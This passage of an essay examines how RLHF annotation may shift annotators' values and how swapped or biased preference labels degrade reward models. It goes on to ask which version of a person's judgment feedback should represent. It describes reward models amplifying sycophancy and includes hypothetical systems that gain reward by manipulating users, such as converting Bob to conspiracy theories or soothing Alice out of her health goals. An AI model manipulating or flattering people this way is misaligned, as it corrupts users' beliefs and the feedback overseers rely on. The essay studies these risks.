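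Agreement of 60 percent could also come from people whose preferences differ but never change. If half the annotators had a 77 percent chance of choosing A and the other half a 33 percent chance, A would get 55 percent overall and about 60 percent of people would repeat their choice. A third round could help distinguish these explanations. If every choice adds another 0.4, agreement between the second and third rounds rises to 62 percent, while with fixed preferences it stays at 60. But detecting that difference reliably would take more than ten thousand comparisons per round, and people who remember their earlier clicks would also become more consistent.

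A shift in the answers on one pair can spread to other pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between all pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this result assumes a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score.

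If there is a third response, C, which annotators score 0.05 below A and 0.15 above B, a suggestion for B can reverse the ranking of A and C. When the suggestion appears only in comparisons of A and B, A's average win rate falls from 53 to 48 percent, while C's stays at 51 percent. The reward model then ranks C above A, even though 51 percent of annotators still choose A when they compare the two directly.

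Training the AI model can turn a small change in the labels into a much larger change in the model's answers. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The trained model then chooses A 88 percent of the time if A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, and 12 percent of the time if it is 0.2 lower. In this example, a suggestion that changed 10 labels in 100 changes 76 answers in 100. Real training only approximates this formula, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

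The shift changes the model's general behaviour only if it also favours a recognisable kind of response. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition for sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's false belief. They consider all pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average when the average log odds of choosing them over the corrections is above zero.

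A reward model can favour correction overall even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 55 percent of the time in nine pairs, but only 2 percent of the time in a tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. The average log odds of choosing agreement are about −0.21, so the reward model favours correction overall. If an influence raises the log odds of agreement by 0.4 in every pair, the average rises to about 0.19 and the reward model favours agreement.

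Shapira and colleagues also had public reward models score responses to many prompts that contained a user's mistake. Each prompt had 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment didn't alter any annotators' labels, so it supports only the second half of the argument, that selection amplifies a bias already present in the rewards.

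### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Wu, who found that annotators seldom objected to swapped responses, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained two kinds of reward model on the data. One was a version of DeBERTa with 86 million parameters, and the other was a version of Gemma with 2 billion. Wu tested both models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

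The reward margin is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. For DeBERTa, it halved when Wu swapped an estimated 16.3 percent of the labels, and for Gemma, when Wu swapped an estimated 32.6 percent. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher, changed much less. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that differ from those of a model trained on the original labels |
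|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10 percent of labels swapped, the model changed which answer it scored higher in about one pair in nine, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of these changes offset one another. A company that monitored only accuracy would probably not investigate a drop that small.

Margins can shrink without making the ranking worse. If every score gap halved, the reward model would still put the responses in the same order, and engineers could restore the original effect by halving the penalty $\lambda$. The reversed verdicts are therefore stronger evidence of damage than the smaller margins.

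Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found a similar pattern across four datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They describe accuracy as largely unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels were wrong, though at 30 percent the models had lost between 5 and 21 percent of their best accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent instead of reversing. Wu saw the same loss of confidence in DeBERTa. As the share of swapped labels rose to half, its confident correct predictions fell from 39 percent of test pairs to almost none, and its confident wrong predictions did not increase.

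Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the original labels are already noise, so swapping 16.3 percent of them can leave more than 16.3 percent wrong.

Errors on close pairs did more harm than errors on clear ones. In another test, Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels, choosing them by the size of the reward margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins reversed 23 percent of DeBERTa's predictions, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins reversed 40 percent, nearly as many as training on random labels did. Annotators are also easiest to sway on close pairs. A shift of 0.4 changes about 10 choices in 100 when the gap is 0.2, but fewer than one in 100 when the gap is 4.

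Wu also checked whether the damaged reward models chose worse responses, using best-of-N selection, in which an AI model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, a model wrote 64 responses, and a reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. It scored the undamaged reward model's picks 0.335 points higher than a random response. This improvement shrank as Wu swapped more labels and disappeared when 50 percent were swapped. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew.

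Rising scores are inevitable here, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first eight. They are still a useful warning to developers who treat a rising reward as progress. The result at 50 percent is also unsurprising, since labels swapped half the time contain no information about which response people preferred. The judge was a reward model trained on the same dataset, so the test measures the loss relative to the original labels, not to what people would prefer.

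### Why random swaps understate the problem

Random swaps pull an average towards 50 percent, but not past it unless they affect more than half the labels. If response A gets 55 percent of choices and a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, A's share falls to 53 percent. With enough data, the reward model would still rank A first, so much of the harm to the ranking comes from having too few labels. A shared suggestion that lowers A's share to 45 percent would put the wrong response ahead in a dataset of any size.

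In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random labeling errors with errors that leaned one way. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and Dr. DPO, a variant meant to tolerate wrong labels. In one condition they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped them by response length so that shorter responses seemed better.

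| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

The figures show accuracy on test comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by less than half a point, but flipping the same share based on length lowered it by 9 points. Under the length-based flips, Dr. DPO did worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned the false rule that shorter is better. When an annotator comes to favour cautious responses, their labels change in a way that is more like the length-based flips than the random ones, though people's shifts are unlikely to follow a single feature so neatly.

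Methods for repairing labels have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in simulated control tasks, existing methods had trouble detecting errors tied to features of the options. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a new method found wrong labels more reliably when they contradicted a clear preference, but no method could undo wrong labels when the preference was slight.

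*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a method that uses the content of the two responses to estimate the chance that each label is wrong. It assumes that people have a stable intention, which distraction or tampering corrupts. If an annotator has really changed her mind, the method could treat her new view as corruption and pull the reward model back towards the old one.

### The missing experiment

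These studies start with labels that the researchers altered. To find out how much annotation alters people, researchers would have to randomly assign them to different kinds of work and measure their values separately from their labels. The experiment needs four groups, all reading the same pairs of responses.

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Readers | Read each pair and answer factual questions, such as which response mentions a manager |
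| Annotators | Choose the better response in each pair |
| Assisted annotators | Choose the better response with an AI suggestion on the screen |
| Late choosers | Read each pair, and choose only after the second measurement |

If annotators changed more than readers did, judging the responses would have had an effect beyond that of reading them. Both groups should get the same pay, time and information about how their work will be used, because Treiman and colleagues found that people behave differently when they believe they are training an AI.

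All four groups would take a test of values before the work, just after it and several weeks later. On the test, participants could advise a friend about a dispute with a neighbour, or divide real money between a safe project and a promising but risky one. The researchers would need three versions of the test, given in random order, so that participants couldn't repeat answers they remembered.

If some annotators become more cautious and others bolder, the average won't move, so the researchers would also have to check whether each person's values moved towards her own choices. That check has the same flaw as Brehm's experiment, but the researchers could measure how much apparent movement the flaw produces by using the late choosers as a rate-rate-choose control.

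Annotators and late choosers could also rate some of the responses before and after, to measure any change in how much they like particular answers. The late choosers are a control only for the second measurement, because by the third they have made choices too. The main comparison for lasting effects is between annotators and readers.

Half of the assisted annotators should see suggestions that favour caution, and the other half should see suggestions that favour directness. If both kinds of suggestion shift answers by the same amount in opposite directions, the two halves will differ by twice that amount. With 50 people in each half, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations in each direction.

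For the other comparisons, each group needs about $15.7/d^2$ people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent threshold. That is about 100 people per group for d = 0.4, the larger of the two pooled estimates from corrected free-choice studies, and about 230 for d = 0.26, the smaller. If a quarter of participants are likely to miss the final test, the researchers should recruit about a third more.

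The required sample also depends on how reliable the values test is. If only 70 percent of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people, a true effect of 0.4 would appear as 0.33, and each group would need about 140 people. Adjusting for scores on the first test would cut that number by about a third if first and later scores have a correlation of 0.6.

Both pooled estimates concern liking for items such as snacks and holidays, and a change in values could well be smaller. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 would take almost 1,600 people per group. A null result from a study with 100 people per group would make a large shift unlikely, but would be weak evidence against a small one. A small shift could still matter if it affected every annotator in the same direction.

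### What the practical checks can detect

A company can look for shifts in its own labels without waiting for such an experiment. Four checks take fairly little work, but each misses something important.

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat items after a delay | Random answers, and changes between the two rounds | Shifts before the first round, or influences present in both |
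| Reword items | Answers that depend on surface wording | A changed value that the annotator applies to both versions |
| Collect a first label without assistance | How far a suggestion moves the answer to that item | What the annotator learned from earlier suggestions |
| Give the same items to fresh annotators | Drift among experienced annotators | Influences that affect both groups |

The most familiar check is to repeat items, and its results depend on how close two answers must be to count as the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike two AI responses were and later saw some pairs again with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, but two ratings picked at random on a five-point scale would be that close about half the time.

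The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a stricter standard, whether people preferred the same response again, which they did in 68 percent of comparisons. Slight preferences had been the least stable, so the researchers evaluated their reward model only on comparisons that people had marked "much better". This gives a cleaner test, but a company that did the same would leave out the close decisions in which people's values are most likely to conflict.

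Companies can learn more from repeated items by counting how many answers change in each direction. In the worked example, if a suggestion for B appears between the two rounds, about 30 annotators in 100 switch from A to B and 20 switch from B to A. Random errors would produce equal numbers. The agreement rate would not reveal this difference because it changes by only one point.

Reworded items help show whether someone is responding to the content or repeating a remembered answer. Someone has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, which was doubtful for some of the prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues compared. Neither repeated nor reworded items can reveal annotators who consistently misread a criterion. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups use them differently.

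Having annotators label an item before they see the AI's suggestion is the most direct check on the suggestion's influence, but these first labels become less informative as annotators pick up the AI's leanings. The company could therefore compare these labels with those of people who have never seen the AI's suggestions.

Fresh annotators provide that comparison, and using them is the only one of the four checks that can reveal a shift from before monitoring began. To detect a fall in A's share from 55 to 45 percent, the company would need about 390 labels from fresh annotators and as many from experienced ones, if every label came from a different person. Detecting a 3-point shift would take more than 4,000 from each group. The company could pool many prompts of the same type to reach these numbers, but it would need even more labels if people on the same team tend to answer alike.

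A difference between the groups wouldn't show which one is right. Experienced annotators may have learned to spot invented court cases, or they may have absorbed a reviewer's preferences. The company could ask both groups to explain a sample of their labels and have someone check the factual claims. It could also have the experienced annotators label new items without suggestions after a few weeks away from the task. If their labels moved back towards the fresh group's, the earlier difference was probably an answer shift. If not, they might have gained a skill or changed their values, and only questions unrelated to the work would help tell which.

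Statistical tests on the finished reward model are less useful for detecting shifted answers. Wu found that one test could detect random swaps in as few as 10 percent of labels, but it required training several models and comparing them with models trained on labels known to be clean. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. When they combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the responses themselves explained 53 percent of the variation, down from 89 and 77 percent for the separate datasets. The method can thus reveal that annotators were applying different standards, but it would miss a suggestion that moved every annotator by the same amount, because that shift would create no such disagreement.

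Most existing datasets don't allow even the simple checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, and that many datasets lack reworded items or timing information. They suggest repeating a small subset of items to keep the cost down. A company could also send a random few percent of items to fresh annotators without showing them suggestions, and record when the annotator made each label, what was on the screen and how many labels she had already made that day.

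## What feedback is evidence of if giving it changes people

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has just learned he has pancreatic cancer, and asks how long people with it usually live. A blunt response gives the survival figures and adds that treatment mostly slows the disease. A gentle response says that every case is different and suggests questions for his doctor.

Suppose an annotator picks the blunt response to medical questions 35 percent of the time before she starts the job. After six weeks of labelling medical conversations under guidelines that favour directness, she picks it 69 percent of the time. A month after the job ends, with no guidelines in front of her, she picks it 55 percent of the time.

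In the Bradley-Terry model, those figures correspond to reward gaps of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of the blunt response. A reward model fitted to her views from before the job would rank the gentle response higher, and one fitted to either later set would favour the blunt one. Pooling equal numbers of answers from all three times gives the blunt response 53 percent, which was not her view at any of those times. No experiment has shown that annotation changes anyone this way. If it does, a company that trains on its labels has already chosen the views she held during the job, because its database holds only what she clicked during the six weeks.

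### Before, during or after

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the options formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system collects reward from a function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ can change both the situation $s_t$ and the person:

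$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $U$ is the total the system tries to maximise over $H$ steps. The system's designers have to choose which $\theta$ to use in the sum.

| Whose judgment counts | The case for it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start ($\theta_0$) | The system gains no direct reward from changing her | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
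| The person at each moment ($\theta_t$) | She is the one living through that moment | Changing her can raise the total |
| The person at the end ($\theta_H$) | People refine what they want over time | Successful manipulation counts as success |
| The person after ideal reflection ($\theta^*$) | Reflection corrects ignorance and bias | Nobody can observe it |
| Every version of the person | No version ends up worse off | There may be nothing the system can do |

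An example about a man called Bob shows the danger of adding up judgments made at the time. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system with three steps does best by converting him, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence, meaning that every highest-scoring policy changes how the person's views develop, compared with a policy of doing nothing. The term doesn't imply intention. Shortening the horizon to two steps removes this incentive, but short horizons can create others. A recommender system that looks only one click ahead does best by showing clickbait, and later loses the user's trust.

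Judging the system by Bob's initial state protects him only if that state is good. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later has doubts, the system scores best by drawing him back into conspiracy theories. Collecting fresh feedback might not free him, because by then he would again ask for conspiracy theories. This rule can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows this initial ambition urges him to become one, and he ends up hating the life of a poet.

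Relying on a person's final judgment has the opposite weakness. For example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained for her eventual satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF, as usually applied to chatbots, resembles this last rule. An annotator judges a response after reading it, so flattery or a false air of authority can sway the label. They also class the method as short-sighted, so training can reward a response for winning the annotator over as she reads but doesn't directly reward changing her over six weeks. It could do so if developers trained systems on long-term interactions with the same people and counted their later ratings.

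Appealing to reflection helps with only some changes in values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This helps if the annotator moved towards bluntness because she learned that patients with a clear prognosis make better plans, since her later view is then better informed. But if six weeks of guidelines simply made her care less about comfort, more information may not favour either view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the challenge of genuine value change. Averaging her past and present views doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the weights.

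Carroll and colleagues propose giving no version of the person priority. Under their rule, a system may take only actions that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the annotator could come to have, and it should choose the best of those. The annotator's earlier and later selves would both object to an invented survival figure, so a system could safely learn to avoid one, but they would disagree about bluntness. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot that has to answer the patient.

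The baseline is clearer for the annotator herself, because doing nothing means not giving her the job. A randomly assigned control group would therefore measure how much she changed, but not whether the change was good or bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems bad and influence that seems good. If the system introduced Bob to difficult novels that he came to love, the scores could be identical to those in a case that seems bad, but few people would object.

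### What the annotator is there to do

The answer depends partly on why the company asked for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and exercising their own authority. A shift in an annotator's values matters differently in each role.

Under extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. Coyne counts InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. If the designers would pick the blunt response 60 percent of the time, the training is working when the annotator moves from 35 percent towards 60. At 69 percent she has overshot, and the designers can overrule her. Her view before the job doesn't affect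 the quality of the data. Good data doesn't settle whether an employer should change how a worker thinks about dying people.

Feedback can be evidence about a fact, such as whether the survival figures are right. The annotator's values then matter only if they affect her accuracy, for instance if she has come to like blunt answers and so checks them less carefully. By Condorcet's jury theorem, more annotators usually make the evidence stronger. If each is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 25 annotators is right 85 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. But if the same misleading guideline cuts each annotator's accuracy to 45 percent, the majority is right only 31 percent of the time with 25 annotators and 16 percent with 101.

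Feedback can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find the blunt response cruel. Annotators are useful for this because they resemble the rest of the community, but the job may change them so that they no longer do. If it does, their views from before the job, or the views of new annotators, are better evidence. An annotator hired for her skill at predicting how others will react is an exception, because she can change her own mind about bluntness and still know what would upset people.

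The third role is authority. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind the company because of who made them. This would require the annotators to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company to agree to be bound. Coyne would give them questions such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Whether a chatbot should give a prognosis before a doctor has might be a similar question.

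People with authority are allowed to change their minds. A legislator who votes differently after hearing from patients has done the job properly, so the annotator's later view may have the stronger claim. But the cause of the change matters more in this role than in the others. If the company's guidelines caused it, the company is collecting its own opinion and attributing it to the public. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which designers appear to defer to annotators but keep control by selecting them for agreement, training them on worked examples and overruling them. Guidelines that shift annotators' values could have the same result, even if the company overruled nobody and every annotator sincerely held her new view.

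Coyne thinks authority can't be combined with extension, because authority requires independence from the designers. But authority can be combined with evidence. Juries, for example, have a claim on people's obedience both because they are randomly chosen and because they tend to reach the truth.

A single question such as "Which response is better?" leaves annotators to guess their role. Some will apply what they think is company policy, and others will answer for themselves. If both groups' values changed in the same way, only the second group's labels would fully reflect the change. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions and collecting labels for each in its own way. In the medical case, that means asking separately about the figures, the risk of cruelty and whether to answer at all. Tone could be left to the designers, since it isn't a factual question and the chatbot is their product.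 This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each dimension counts.

### When a change is legitimate

Judging cases can teach people what they value. After reading dozens of replies that left patients unaware they had only months to live, an annotator may realise how much she cares that people have time to settle their affairs. Perhaps she had always cared about this but never connected it with chatbots. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A company that kept correcting annotators to match its original guidelines would risk preventing legitimate changes.

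Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard it is to recognise such learning from choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, such as the number of dependent children and the years on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons and repeated six of them. They analysed the answers of 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, with more changes on hard ones.

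About half the participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to trust their later answers, or they may have been tired, which would be a reason to trust the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from people's choices alone and need their reasons too.

The answers of the 153 people in the least consistent group were even harder to interpret. A model trained on one session predicted their answers less well as they made more comparisons, and this trend was clear for three of the four sessions tested. Steady random error would have made the predictions equally bad throughout, so either these people's standards were changing or they were becoming more careless. Everyone in the study made comparisons, so it can't show that making them caused the change.

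Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions for acceptable influence on a person's preferences:

- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't set her immediate wants against her deeper values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she supports what happened when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence:** the change stays within limits on size and speed.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it doesn't make the beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
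- **Empowerment:** when it is unclear what she wants, it keeps her options open.

They wrote these conditions for AI systems that people use, but they also regard asking for a preference as itself an intervention, so the conditions can apply to annotation.

Later endorsement is the most appealing of these and the easiest to satisfy by manipulation. In Kanwal and Tran's formula, the person judges the whole history by the preferences she has at the end, so Bob would approve of his conversion and Alice of her fast food. Asking the annotator after a month is better than asking on her last day, since some of the pressure will have faded, but she will still be judging by preferences that the job changed.

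Her employer could also ask her before she starts which influences she would accept. She might welcome patients' accounts of how they received bad news, but reject being worn down by repetition. There is a much stronger case that a change is legitimate if she would have accepted it beforehand and still accepts it later. The test isn't conclusive, because people sometimes come to value an experience they would have refused. When her earlier and later answers conflict, keeping both is safer than picking one.

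Another possible sign that a change is legitimate is that the person knew what was influencing her. The experiments on AI suggestions give reasons to doubt this sign, because warnings didn't weaken a biased writing assistant's effect and people misjudged how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. Someone can also know about an influence and still be misled by it, or learn something true without noticing. Telling annotators what might change them is still important for their consent to the work.

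People in choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, so giving good reasons for a preference doesn't show that the preference rests on them. A better test is to challenge the reason and see whether the preference changes. If the annotator says that blunt answers help patients plan, a researcher could show her evidence that gentle answers with a follow-up question help just as much. If her preference for bluntness didn't weaken at all, something else was probably supporting it. The same test should apply to her original preference for gentleness, which may have rested only on habit.

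Limiting how much preferences change doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation. A move from 35 to 69 percent could be justified if the annotator began with a false belief about what patients want, while a three-point shift could come entirely from a button's position. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the right comparison depends on the setting, and for an AI tutor it might be the influence of a human tutor. They add that leaving people's preferences alone can be the wrong standard when those preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

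### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and they change, sometimes without becoming better informed. Choosing among someone's past and present preferences therefore requires a further standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with the standards for its role, which those affected should agree on. For a general chatbot, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

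On this view, annotators' labels have always been judgments of how good a response is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than reports of what the annotators wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. The answers are good evidence that users would enjoy the chatbot, but poor evidence about whether it should generate those stories.

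The annotator's shift would then matter only if it made her a better or worse judge of medical advice. Thinking about the role may also suggest an answer that neither response offered. A good assistant might first ask the patient how much he wants to know, and let him choose between bluntness and comfort.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide the content of the standard, but people still have to say what a good assistant does, and annotation could change their views on that too. An advantage of their approach is that people can argue for and against a stated standard, which is harder to do with recorded clicks.

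Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the practical reply that imperfect feedback already trains useful systems. InstructGPT is good evidence for this, because people who had supplied none of its training data preferred its outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the annotators who had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of the reply. They think a single reward score can be adequate for tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework.

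This argument is persuasive when one response is clearly better, but weaker for the two answers to the cancer patient. If the job pushed annotators towards bluntness, and the same annotators later tested the model, they would approve of the bluntness it had learned from them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that more labels may not remove this kind of systematic shift. The success of RLHF is therefore a good reason to keep training on people's labels, but it gives us little reason to think that a close call about bluntness measures what people value.

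### What "ground truth" would mean

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the labels used to test a model, which engineers often call "ground truth", are more like survey measurements, since they depend on the questions and the interface as well as on people's preferences. The standard for a correct label depends on the label's purpose, and so does the information that should accompany it.

| Purpose of the label | What would make it correct | What the dataset should record |
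|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Agreement with the designers | The designers' own labels for a sample, and each version of the guidelines |
| Give evidence about a fact | The fact | The annotator's expertise and the sources she checked |
| Give evidence about a community | The spread of views in a named population at a given date | How the company recruited annotators, their views before the job, and every individual answer |
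| Exercise authority | No outside standard, though the procedure can be unfair | Who chose the annotators and how, what the company told them, and any decisions it overruled |
| Help define a good assistant | The agreed standard for the role | The standard and the annotator's reasons |

The phrase "ground truth" fits best when annotators apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, and even then it describes the designers' own labels better. When annotators have the authority to decide for themselves, a label is a decision, so a later change of mind doesn't show that it was mistaken. When they represent a community, 35 percent support for bluntness is a finding about that community, and reducing it to a majority vote for gentleness discards most of that information.

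In the medical case, the dataset should keep the annotator's answers from before, during and after the job as separate, dated records, along with the time and interface details that help detect shifts. A useful entry might record that in week six, under the third version of the guidelines, she was asked what she would want as the patient and chose the blunt response because it would give her time to plan. An engineer could then decide whether that answer belongs in a reward model for patients who have never seen the guidelines.
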